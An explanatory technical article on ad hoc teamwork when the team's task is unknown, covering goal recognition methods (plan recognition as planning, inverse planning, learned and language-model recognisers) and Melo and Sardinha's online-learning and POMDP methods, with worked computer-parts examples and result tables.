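# Inferring a team's task from teammates' behaviour in ad hoc teamwork

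## What is ad hoc teamwork when the task is unknown?

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent, such as a robot or a program, that can join a team and help it without having trained with its teammates or agreed beforehand on who does what. In most research on the problem, the agent knows what the team is trying to achieve. Sometimes it doesn't, and has to work out the task from what its teammates do, usually while it is already taking part.

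In *HOTSPOT*, Ribeiro, Henriques and colleagues (2024) put a mobile robot in this position. The robot and a person have to collect objects together in an open laboratory space. The person knows the task but does not announce it. The robot has a library of tasks that it may have performed in the past, and it must work out which of them the person is doing, how the person is doing it, and what it should do itself. If it identifies the wrong task, it may perform that task well even though nobody needs it done. Most of the time the robot does not know where the person is. It can ask aloud about the current state of the task, and the language-processing models that interpret the answers were about 80% accurate.

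### Where the problem comes from

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the challenge in its present form in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They called on other researchers to create an agent that works efficiently and robustly with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which every member can contribute. The designer controls only that agent. They illustrate the challenge with a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several passers-by rush to help. The passers-by all want the same outcome, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language. Machines face the same problem when rescue robots from different countries arrive at an earthquake site, or when a new program has to work with old ones that nobody can change any more.

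Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents. The evaluator draws a task from a domain, draws a team that can do it, removes one member at random and substitutes each candidate in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate. The candidates know the domain and the pool of possible teammates, but not which teammates they will get. Stone and colleagues do not specify whether the candidates also know which task was drawn.

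This hardly matters at the bicycle accident, where everyone can see what the team is trying to do. Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task*, argued that an agent may well not know its team's task, and that the original challenge already implied this. They divided ad hoc teamwork into three sub-problems: task identification (what the team is doing), teammate identification (how the others are doing it) and planning (what the newcomer should do about it). Each has an older literature. Plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, both infer an aim from observed behaviour. But the learner in inverse reinforcement learning typically watches an expert from outside, whereas an ad hoc agent acts alongside the expert, whose next move may be a reaction to the agent's last one. The sub-problems also cannot be fully separated in practice, because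 the agent cannot interpret an action as a sign of the task without some idea of how its teammates choose actions.

### Rewards, policies and beliefs

Melo and Sardinha illustrate the basic concepts with a small example. A company sells computer packages for $25, each made from an LCD panel and a motherboard. Two programs buy and assemble the parts, one optimised for monitors and the other for desktop computers. One of them fails, and a general-purpose agent replaces it without knowing which one failed. Supplier A charges $10 for a panel, $7 for a motherboard and $2 for shipping; supplier B charges $7, $7 and $5. If both buyers order from the same supplier, they pay for shipping once. It costs another $2 if the remaining program has to do the job it was not optimised for.

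A *reward function* assigns a number to every outcome, which here is a combination of purchases. The task is the reward function that the whole team shares. Suppose the newcomer is replacing the monitor program. If it buys a panel from A while its partner buys a motherboard from A, the company earns 25 − 17 − 2 = $6. If both buy panels, one from each supplier, there is no package to sell and the company loses $24. Replacing the desktop program is a different task, with slightly different rewards.

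A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A *best response* is the action that does best for the team, given what the others do. When the partner is buying a panel from A, the newcomer's best response is a motherboard from A, which earns $4 if the monitor program has failed and $6 if the desktop program has. In tasks with many steps, an action also affects what is possible later, so the goal is to maximise the expected sum of all future rewards, with each step's reward multiplied by a further discount factor between 0 and 1.

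The newcomer does not know which table applies, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each candidate task. *Bayes' rule* says how an observation should change it:

new probability of a task = old probability × probability of the observation if that were the task ÷ overall probability of the observation.

In an invented example, a desktop specialist starts by buying a motherboard 90% of the time, a monitor specialist does so 30% of the time, and the newcomer initially considers the two equally likely. After its partner buys one motherboard, the probability that the partner is the desktop specialist rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second motherboard raises it to 0.9 if the same frequencies hold. Both results depend on the 90% and 30% frequencies, which come from the newcomer's assumptions about its partner.

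The last concept is the *partially observable Markov decision problem*, or POMDP, a standard model of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden. It specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them, what the agent may observe in each state, and the rewards. Since the agent never sees the state directly, it keeps a belief over states, updates that belief after every action and observation, and follows a policy that maps beliefs to actions. Task inference fits this model if the task is treated as part of the hidden state. The agent can then choose an action partly because the teammates' reaction will help reveal the task. One of Melo and Sardinha's two algorithms uses a POMDP, and the other learns from its errors in predicting the teammate.

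### Why the task was usually known

Early researchers seem to have fixed the task mainly to keep the problem manageable. If the newcomer knows both the task and its teammates' behaviour, it only has to plan, which is already hard. In one of the first studies, which Stone and colleagues summarise, Stone and Kraus paired a "teacher" with a less capable "learner" at a row of slot machines. The teacher knows every machine's average payoff and exactly how the learner chooses, but it must still decide whether to play the best machine or a worse one whose result would teach the learner something useful. Later work made the teammates' behaviour unknown but kept the task known. The popular test domains encouraged this because their rules set the goal. In the pursuit game, four predators must surround a prey on a grid, and in robot soccer the aim is to score.

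Later work continued to treat the task as given. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the task among the inputs to the problem, next to the list of teammates, and cites two works on methods for recognising which task a teammate is carrying out. In 2024, *Experimenting with Planning and Reasoning in Ad Hoc Teamwork Environments* (Costa, Santos and colleagues) observed that planners using large language models had mostly relied on prompts that already state the task, which an ad hoc agent cannot count on having.

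Papers on task inference often refer to an earlier method, PLASTIC, but disagree about what it does. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues explicitly assume that all the agents share a goal and that the ad hoc agent fully knows the domain, including its reward function. They also assume that teammates may react to the agent's latest actions but do not learn over time. Only the teammates' behaviour is unknown, and the agent handles this with a library from earlier encounters. In PLASTIC–Model, the library holds predictive models of past teammates, and the agent plans its actions using the models that best predict the present ones. In PLASTIC–Policy, it holds a policy for playing with each past team. Because the present team may not exactly match any past team, Barrett and colleagues soften Bayes' rule for PLASTIC–Model so that no model loses more than half its weight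 over a single wrong prediction. Under the strict rule, a model that gave the observed action zero probability would permanently drop to zero weight.

*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) describes PLASTIC as learning its policies by trial and error from a reward signal, which is fair enough for PLASTIC–Policy. The HOTSPOT paper goes further and credits PLASTIC with handling unknown tasks as well as unknown teammates, which is hard to reconcile with Barrett and colleagues' own account. Their agent observes a reward after each action but does not use it to update its beliefs. PLASTIC–Policy uses reward to learn how to play a known game well with a particular team, not to learn what the game is. The misreading is easy to make because a library entry could just as well represent a team together with its task, and the same matching procedure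 would then identify a task. Later algorithms work roughly this way.

### What task inference takes for granted

Four assumptions recur in the work that does infer the task.

- The teammates know the task. Otherwise their actions would say little about it. The section on teams whose members are not all working on the same thing loosens this.
- The true task belongs to a set that the agent already has. HOTSPOT leaves out any task that the robot has never performed. *RecBayes* (2025) describes an agent that needs no access to the state of the environment or to its teammates' actions, even in training, and yet it too identifies the team and task from a known set. The sections on confident error and on correcting mistakes drop this assumption.
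- The agent receives no reward signal. In Melo and Sardinha's formulation the payoff tables are part of the agent's own model, and the environment pays out nothing, so the agent cannot test a guess by looking at the score. The section on noticing a mistaken inference asks what other evidence could do that job.
- Nobody explains anything. HOTSPOT bends this rule, since the person may speak, although the robot has to manage if they never do. Asking returns as an option in the section on how to act before the task is known.

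Methods differ more in what the agent can see. Melo and Sardinha let it watch every action its teammates take, while Ribeiro and colleagues in 2022 gave it only partial observations of the situation, a case covered in the section on hidden situations. Every method also needs a teammate model, an assumption about how teammates choose actions given a task. Melo and Sardinha assume a teammate who plays a best response to the agent's recent actions.

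### Two things the agent does not know

A team's task is distinct from how its members behave, and the same action can fit different combinations of the two. In one example from the computer company, the newcomer bought a panel from supplier B in the last cycle, and its partner now buys a motherboard from B. The partner may be the desktop specialist, buying motherboards from B whatever anyone else does. Or it may be the monitor specialist, adapting to what it last saw. In that case, it bought the missing part because a second panel would have been useless, even though working outside its speciality costs $2. Both pairs of task and behaviour predict this purchase with certainty, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them.

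However, the right way to help depends on the partner. With the stubborn desktop specialist, the newcomer should keep buying panels, and the company earns $6 a cycle. With the adaptable monitor specialist, the same arrangement earns only $4, and the newcomer would do better to take over buying motherboards and let its partner return to panels.

The newcomer could try buying motherboards for a while to see whether its partner switches, though this would leave them without a package to sell for at least one cycle. If the partner switches, the newcomer learns that its partner adapts, but not what the task is, because an adaptable desktop specialist would have switched too. Melo and Sardinha point out that, for any fixed action by one agent, the other's best response is the same under both reward functions. In their simulation, the newcomer coordinates with its partner within a few cycles but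 still cannot tell for certain which program it has replaced.

One remedy is to make each hypothesis a pair, consisting of a task and a teammate policy. The 2022 formulation by Ribeiro and colleagues gives each candidate task only one teammate policy, which is optimal for that task. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) instead lists combinations of tasks and teammate policies, so the same task can appear several times with different behaviour. The list grows quickly, since three tasks and four styles of behaviour already make twelve entries. But if the agent leaves out the styles to keep the list short, it can mistake an unusual way of doing one task for evidence of another.

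## How do a teammate's actions reveal a goal?

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its observed actions. Most research concerns an observer who only watches. The observer has a list of candidate goals and a record of some or all of the agent's actions, and must determine which goal best explains the record, or how probable each goal is. If the observer knows how likely the record would be under each goal, Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the goals' prior probabilities to give the probability of each goal. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the likelihoods.

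### From plan libraries to planning

Early methods relied on a *plan library*, a collection of known ways to reach each goal, usually written by hand. The observer keeps the goals whose plans contain the actions it has seen. A library for a kitchen might hold a few recipes each for breakfast, lunch and dinner. If somebody takes out bread and then a bowl, the observer looks for recipes that use both in that order. This works as long as people follow the recipes, but if they improvise, nothing in the library matches.

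Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a description of the domain: the starting state and each possible action's requirements, effects and cost. A planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal, can then construct plans when the observer needs them. Ramírez and Geffner kept a candidate goal only if at least one of its lowest-cost plans contained the observed actions in the right order, possibly with other actions in between. To check this, they ran the planner with and without the requirement to include the observed actions, and kept the goal if both plans had the same cost.

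In one of their examples, six lettered blocks stand in a tower, and the agent wants to rebuild some of them into "year", "yeast" or "tray", read from top to bottom. The observer sees the agent take T off A, later take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. The last move fits only "tray", where T goes on top. It would be wasted for "yeast", where T can stay on the table at the bottom, and for "year", which has no T.

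This rule's weakness is that it assumes a perfectly rational agent. One wasted step is enough for the rule to eliminate the true goal, and if the agent wanders a little, the rule may eliminate every goal on the list.

### The cost of complying

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), the same two researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between them is

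Δ(G) = cost of reaching G with O − cost of reaching G without O,

and the likelihood follows from it:

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(βΔ(G))).

If reaching the goal has a higher cost with the observed actions than without them, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls below one half. If the cost is higher without them, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards 1. The positive constant β is the rationality parameter. The larger it is, the more strongly the observer assumes that the agent avoids unnecessary cost.

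Comparing the two costs can distinguish goals that the 2009 test treats alike. Suppose an agent can move only horizontally or vertically at a cost of 1 per step, and its first step is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The step up lies on a lowest-cost path to all three, so the older test keeps them all. But avoiding that step would add 2 to the cost of reaching the middle goal and nothing to the cost of reaching the others, which have equally short paths that start sideways. Δ is therefore −2 for the middle goal and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.5, so if the goals were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 47%, 27% and 27%.

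The formula also works when the agent moves inefficiently. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a "noisy walk" on an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals, A to F, where diagonal steps have length √2. The agent's path isn't a shortest path to any of them. After six steps, the shortest plan for reaching A has length 7 + 3√2 (about 11.2) if it includes the observed steps and 1 + 5√2 (about 8.1) if it doesn't, so Δ is about 3.2. For C, Δ is only about 0.8. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, which favours C by more than seven to one without ruling out either goal. By step 11, the agent's real destination, E, has nearly all the probability.

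The formula is an approximation because it uses only the best plan of each kind, regardless of how many such plans there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a likelihood of about one quarter, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that the effects of actions are certain and that everyone knows the starting situation.

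The tests covered six domains, with results averaged over 15 problems at each level of observation. The hardest was a blocks domain with 20 possible words. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones, but an average of six words tied for the top when the observer saw 10% of the actions, compared with 1.1 when it saw all of them. The calculation took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but it never ranked the true word at the top when 10% of the actions were visible, and did so only 73% of the time when all of them were. It did much better in the other five domains. Still, when the planner overestimates the cost of a goal, the error directly affects the likelihood.

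### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, started from a psychological question, namely how people infer goals from so little behaviour. Their answer has the same basic structure, but it assigns a probability to every single action. The agent prefers actions that are better for its goal without always choosing the best one. The *softmax* rule expresses this:

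P(action | situation, goal) = e^(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions.

The value of an action is the negative of the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a path to get the path's likelihood under each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a belief about the goal. Baker and colleagues call this *inverse planning* because the observer runs a planning model in reverse.

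A corridor with a possible goal at each end is enough to show the arithmetic. Whichever goal the teammate has, a step towards it is worth 1 more than a step away, and the observer initially gives both goals 50%. With only two actions, the softmax rule becomes

P(step towards the goal) = e^β ÷ (e^β + 1).

For β = 1 this is 2.718 ÷ 3.718 = 0.731, which leaves 0.269 for a step away. The teammate now takes three steps left. If its goal is on the left, the probability of this is 0.731³ = 0.391. If its goal is on the right, it is 0.269³ = 0.0195. The belief in the left goal is therefore

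(0.5 × 0.391) ÷ (0.5 × 0.391 + 0.5 × 0.0195) = 0.95.

There is a shortcut for other values of β. Each step left multiplies the odds by e^β, so three steps multiply them by e^(3β).

| β | Chance that a step goes towards the goal | Odds for the left goal after three steps left | Belief in the left goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | e^1.5 = 4.48 to 1 | 4.48 ÷ 5.48 = 82% |
| 1 | 73% | e^3 = 20.1 to 1 | 20.1 ÷ 21.1 = 95% |
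| 2 | 88% | e^6 = 403 to 1 | 403 ÷ 404 = 99.8% |

The teammate acts the same way in all three rows, so the observer's remaining doubt ranges from 18% to 0.2% only because its assumptions about the teammate differ. If the observer sets β too high, it becomes overconfident.

A value of β also means little without the units of reward. Suppose each step in the corridor has a reward of −1 and the observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's formula. Every route to the left end includes the three observed steps, so their likelihood under that goal is 1. A teammate heading for the right end would take six extra steps, three going left and three coming back, so Δ = 6 and the likelihood is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6β)). With β = 1, the left goal gets 99.8%, as in the bottom row of the table. The methods are consistent here. The table assumes that a step in the wrong direction leads to 1 less total reward than a step in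 the right one, but the difference is now 2 because the teammate has to undo the wrong step.

All these calculations assume that the teammate knows its situation. A teammate that walks left because it wrongly believes the right-hand door is locked would appear to have a goal on the left. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extends recognition by planning to agents that see only part of the situation and whose actions have uncertain effects. The observer must then share the agent's whole model of the problem except the goal.

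### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues compared several versions of inverse planning with human judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of an "alien" moving through a maze of 17 × 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien reached its goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. One version assumed a single fixed goal, a second allowed the goal to change on the way, and a third allowed one intermediate stop. The researchers also tested a rule of thumb that used only the latest move.

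The version with changing goals matched people best, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the version with a stop and 0.82 for the one with a fixed goal. But the rule of thumb reached 0.96, so most of these animations hardly tested whether people reason about whole paths. The better evidence comes from the few that did. When the alien walked around the wall although it could have taken a shortcut through the gap, people rated the goal at the top nearly twice as likely as the one at the bottom, even while the alien's latest moves fitted both equally well. The rule of thumb does not predict this difference. In a second experiment, 16 people saw complete paths in 95 trials and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The changing-goal version reached 0.95 and the rule of thumb 0.91, while the other two fell below 0.6 because their predictions could not vary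 between points on the same path.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal version worked best with a rationality parameter of β = 0.5, and the changing-goal version with β = 2. A model that doesn't allow the goal to change can explain a detour only by treating the agent as erratic, so each action counts as weaker evidence of its goal. However, these results measure agreement with people's judgments, which can also be wrong. The participants also had the considerable advantage of knowing the full list of goals.

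### Planners who make mistakes

The softmax rule models mistakes as random slips at individual steps. In the corridor, a step left followed by a step right returns the belief to its starting value. But in real mistakes, people often fail to think far enough ahead, follow a bad plan quite consistently, and turn back when they notice.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models boundedly rational agents by putting the randomness in their planning rather than in their actions. The simulated agent draws a random limit on how many situations it may consider, runs a slightly random search within that limit, and follows the partial plan it finds. It plans again only when it reaches the end of the plan or something unexpected happens.

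The observer cannot see the agent's plans, so it must infer them together with the goal. It starts with a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a possible plan. Whenever the agent acts, the observer extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it drops the weak ones and can propose new ones, which may include goals it discarded earlier. Extending plans only when they run out saves a lot of computation, because the observer doesn't have to work out complete plans for every goal in advance.

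In one domain used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that uses its only key on the nearest door can make the gem permanently unreachable. Recognition by planning handles this badly because it assumes that the goal is still achievable. In a pilot study comparing their method with a softmax observer, eight people judged the agent's goal at regular intervals along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The new method's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax observer. On one path with a detour, the softmax observer still favoured the yellow gem after the agent had turned back, since it treated turning back as a fairly ordinary mistake. The study was small, and because the researchers designed the paths to show up mistakes, the gap may be smaller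 on ordinary behaviour.

The method also held up reasonably well when the agent did not match its assumptions. Five people produced 30 paths each in two domains. Three quarters of the way along a path, the true goal ranked first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a blocks domain. For simulated agents with softmax-style noise, the figure in the maze was 58%. Every test used a finite list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this restriction by using what the observer has seen to propose goals. For instance, when an agent puts an "i" on an "n", "pink" becomes a candidate. The paper's agent model combines limited planning with a softmax choice of actions.

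### Learned recognisers

An observer can also learn from examples how agents behave. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) illustrates why this can help. A person leaves home for either the grocery store to the northeast or their workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, but this person always takes the one that starts north through a park. Today they walk east. An observer who assumes efficient behaviour considers the two destinations about equally likely, but one who has seen the earlier walks would guess the workplace.

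GRAIL learns one policy per candidate goal from recorded demonstrations, then checks which policy's actions are closest to those it observes, without running a planner. In a small grid world where agents had systematic preferences, it identified goals almost perfectly, while a method that learns efficient behaviour by trial and error scored 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When the agents were merely inefficient, GRAIL's advantage was about 0.1 to 0.3. However, an ad hoc agent meets its teammate for the first time and has no recordings of them. It would have to learn from recordings of other people, which could mislead it if the new teammate has different preferences.

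Large language models need no demonstrations, since they may already have learned how people do common tasks. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four models a formal description of the domain, the candidate goals and some of the actions, and asked for the probability of each goal. They compared the models with a *landmark* method, which lists the actions that every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have already occurred. The table shows how often the true goal was among the top-ranked goals across four domains.

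| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, did no better with the full record than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it relied on what is usually plausible and made little use of the actions. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, improved as it saw more of the record, but mostly towards the end. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, did well early on, partly because the scoring counts ties as correct. With a tenth of the record in the blocks domain, it put an average of 6.6 of about 20 goals in first place, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Gusmão and colleagues also found that the models tended to be overconfident when they had seen few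 actions, which is when a helper would have to rely on their guesses.

Like the ad hoc agents described earlier, most of these recognisers choose from a fixed list of goals. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) states the usual assumption that exactly one goal on the list is correct. A team whose members are pursuing different tasks would violate this assumption.

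### What changes when the observer takes part

Unlike a passive observer, an ad hoc agent usually can't wait for more evidence, because by the time the record is complete there is nothing left to help with. The 99% accuracy in the last column is therefore of little use to it, and even the first column may be too optimistic. In these benchmarks, "10% of actions" means a random selection from the whole plan, which can include one of the last steps. An ad hoc agent sees the *first* 10%, which are often the least informative.

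Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on the beginnings of paths, which is closer to the helper's situation. After a quarter of the path in the gem maze, the true gem ranked first in 74% of cases, but its probability was only 0.37, barely above the initial one third. After three quarters, it still ranked first in 74% of cases, and its probability had risen to 0.61. The best guess was therefore often right quite early, but the observer had little reason to trust it. A helper has to decide what to do with such a guess, and it can choose to wait. The method also has to be fast, since a calculation that takes 20 minutes per problem is too slow for helping someone carry a table.

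The second difference is that the newcomer's actions affect what its teammate does. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) notes that researchers classify recognition methods by the role the observed agent plays, and in the simplest case that agent behaves as if nobody were there. A teammate responds to the newcomer, so the likelihood changes from P(action | situation, goal) to P(action | situation, goal, what the newcomer has done).

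Suppose the newcomer and its teammate are carrying a table along the corridor, and the newcomer pulls left because it guesses that the goal is at the left end. A teammate who wants to go left follows 90% of these pulls, and one who wants to go right still follows 60%. After three steps left, the odds for the left goal are (0.9 ÷ 0.6)³ = 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The earlier softmax calculation with β = 1 gives 95%, which is too high because it ignores the newcomer's pulling and treats the steps as the teammate's free choice.

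Help can also remove evidence of a teammate's goal. In the gem maze, the key an agent fetches is strong evidence of which gem it wants, but if a helper brings it every key, the agent never has to choose. Sometimes a teammate's immediate goal concerns the helper. For example, a teammate who steps aside to let the helper through isn't necessarily heading in that direction. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to agents who want to help or obstruct another agent, and whose actions make sense only in light of that other agent's goal.

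The newcomer can also use this influence to test its teammate. At the computer company, it could switch to motherboards and see how its partner responds. When carrying the table, it could stop pulling for a moment and see which way its teammate goes. Matching actions to a library gives no guidance on when such a test is worth the delay. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019) argues that library methods in general do not easily let an observer reason about which observations it needs, and that recognition should be integrated more closely with the observer's own planning.

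## How can an agent infer the task of a repeated game while playing it?

Melo and Sardinha model the newcomer's problem as a repeated game. In each round, the newcomer and its teammates choose actions simultaneously, without communicating, and then see what everyone chose. A shared *payoff matrix* gives the team's reward for every combination of actions. The newcomer has a list of possible matrices, one per task. One matrix, drawn at random before the first round, applies for the whole game. The teammates know the task, but the newcomer knows only each task's prior probability. It never sees the rewards, so it can infer the task only from its teammates' actions.

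To interpret this evidence, the newcomer needs a model of how its teammates choose actions. Melo and Sardinha assume that a teammate plays whichever action would have earned the most, on average, against the newcomer's last few actions. If several actions tie, the teammate may choose any of them, and the newcomer doesn't know how it decides. This is a short-memory version of *fictitious play*, a standard model of learning in games. Such a teammate adapts to the newcomer but does not plan ahead to influence what the newcomer does next. If there are several teammates, the newcomer treats them as a single player who chooses a combination of actions.

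### The whole computer-parts game

Both payoff matrices can be reconstructed from the computer company's prices, its shipping costs and the $2 penalty when the remaining program works outside its speciality. The table shows the company's profit in dollars for one round. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the monitor program has failed and the second if the desktop program has.

| Newcomer buys | Partner: panel from A | Partner: panel from B | Partner: motherboard from A | Partner: motherboard from B |
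|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel from A | −22 | −24 | 6 / 4 | 1 / −1 |
| Panel from B | −24 | −19 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 4 |
| Motherboard from A | 4 / 6 | 2 / 4 | −16 | −21 |
| Motherboard from B | −1 / 1 | 4 / 6 | −21 | −19 |

For example, a panel from B and a motherboard from A cost $14 plus $7 for shipping and sell for $25, which leaves a profit of $4, or $2 if the partner is outside its speciality. Two motherboards from A cost $16 including shipping and bring in nothing.

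In every row, the partner's best purchase is the other part from the same supplier, whichever program has failed. The task affects only the $2 penalty, and in each row the penalty applies either to both of the partner's useful purchases or to neither, so it never changes which one is better. The same is true of the newcomer's best purchase in every column.

### One expert for each task

The first of Melo and Sardinha's two methods comes from online learning, the study of how programs make and revise predictions round by round. An *expert* is any rule that makes a prediction in each round. The method uses one expert per task, and each works as if its task were the real one. It predicts the teammate's next action from the teammate model, dividing the probability equally among tied actions. It also recommends the newcomer's best response to the teammate's recent actions.

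Once the teammate has acted, each expert incurs a loss equal to 1 minus the probability it gave to that action. Its weight is

weight = e^(−γ × total loss so far),

where γ, the learning rate, determines how strongly errors count. The newcomer averages the experts' probabilities using these weights, then picks the most probable combination of its own action and its teammate's.

Suppose one expert gave the observed action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.2, and γ is 0.5. Their losses are 0.1 and 0.8. If they started with equal weights, the better expert now has e^(−0.05) ÷ (e^(−0.05) + e^(−0.4)) = 59% of the total. Bayes' rule would have given it 82%. The difference is larger when an expert gives the observed action a probability of zero. Bayes' rule would eliminate that task permanently, but here the expert's weight falls only to e^(−0.5) = 61% of its previous value. The method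 can therefore recover more easily if the teammate makes a mistake.

### What the regret bound guarantees

The usual measure of such a method is its *regret*, the total loss of the combined prediction minus that of the best single expert. Melo and Sardinha give the bound

regret after n rounds ≤ √((n ÷ 2) × ln(number of tasks)).

For 100 rounds and two tasks, the bound is √(50 × 0.693) = 5.9, so the newcomer would make, in expectation, at most about six more wrong predictions than if it had followed the best expert from the start. With fifty tasks the bound is only 14, because the logarithm of the number of tasks grows slowly. The bound also grows more slowly than the number of rounds, n, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

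However, Melo and Sardinha claim too much when they state this bound for a learning rate that shrinks over time and doesn't depend on the game's length. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, proved that when the length is unknown, no method can guarantee a regret below about 0.653√n at every point in the game. Melo and Sardinha's formula gives 0.589√n for two tasks, because one of their lemmas applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The figure of 5.9 is correct if the newcomer knows in advance that there will be 100 rounds and sets a constant learning rate accordingly. For a shrinking rate, Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved a bound of √(n × ln(number of experts)), which is 8.3 for two tasks and 100 rounds.

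A more serious limitation, which Melo and Sardinha acknowledge, is that the bound takes the history of the game as fixed. It compares the experts on the rounds that were played, but the partner might have behaved differently in those rounds if the newcomer had followed another expert and made different purchases. The bound also counts wrong predictions rather than lost money, so an agent that predicts perfectly has no regret even if it earns $4 a round instead of $6.

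In fact, the method as written can do much worse than that even when its predictions are perfect. In Melo and Sardinha's worked example, the newcomer opens with a panel from B and its partner with a panel from A, and the company loses $24. Each then responds to the other's purchase, so the newcomer buys a motherboard from A, its partner buys one from B, and the company loses $21. If both remember only one round, the next round repeats the first. The newcomer predicts every purchase correctly from the second round on, while the losses alternate between $24 and $21 indefinitely. It could escape this cycle by responding to its prediction of the partner's next purchase instead of the previous purchase. The agent in the simulations must have done something like this, since it earned about $500 in 100 rounds.

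### Planning with the task as a hidden state

Melo and Sardinha's other method accounts for the newcomer's influence on its partner by treating the game as a POMDP. The state consists of the hidden task and both players' most recent actions, which the newcomer can see. In each round, the newcomer chooses a purchase and predicts its partner's, then observes what the partner buys. The model predicts how each purchase will affect the partner's later behaviour, so the newcomer can accept a loss now to get a better response later.

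The agent updates its belief about the task by Bayes' rule, taking the probability of the partner's action from each task's expert. Melo and Sardinha assume that the partner makes no mistakes, so a single action that doesn't fit the true task would rule that task out. They note that both methods extend easily to a partner who chooses any action within a known distance of the best one.

The reward in each round combines prediction and profit:

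reward = (1 − L) × expected payoff − L × M.

L is the probability that the prediction is wrong, and M is the largest gain or loss in the matrix, which is $24 here. The reward is the expected profit if the newcomer is sure to predict correctly, and −24 if it is sure to be wrong. Without the last term, an agent expecting to lose $22 could deliberately predict wrongly, so that L = 1 and the loss no longer counts.

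Melo and Sardinha also tested each half of this reward separately. An agent rewarded only for prediction ignored profit and chose purchases that made its partner easy to predict. One rewarded only for profit earned more but made essentially random predictions. The agent given the combined reward did best on both prediction and profit.

POMDPs cannot in general be solved exactly, so Melo and Sardinha used Perseus, an approximate method that plans for a sample of possible beliefs. All the planning takes place before the game starts, but the computation needed grows quickly with the length of the agent's memory. Two players with four possible purchases each have 16 combinations per round, so there are 16 possible histories with a one-step memory and 4,096 with a three-step memory, and each history is counted once for every possible task.

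### A hundred rounds at the computer company

Melo and Sardinha compared their methods with two other agents. One knows the task and otherwise plans like the POMDP agent. The other uses Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that works by trial and error. It starts with no knowledge of the task or its partner, but unlike the others it observes the profit after every round. The table shows each agent's average total profit in dollars after 100 rounds, over 1,000 simulated games.

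| Agent | One-step memory | Two-step memory | Three-step memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | 571 | 571 | 572 |
| Online learning | 506 | 504 | 498 |
| Planner that knows the task | 523 | 531 | 541 |
| Reinforcement learning | 427 | 273 | −113 |

Reinforcement learning did worse as the memory grew because it had to learn separately what to do after each possible history. It needed about 16 rounds to learn with a one-step memory and about 90 with a three-step memory, by which time the game was nearly over. The other agents had no feedback on profit, but they already knew the possible payoff matrices and how the partner would respond.

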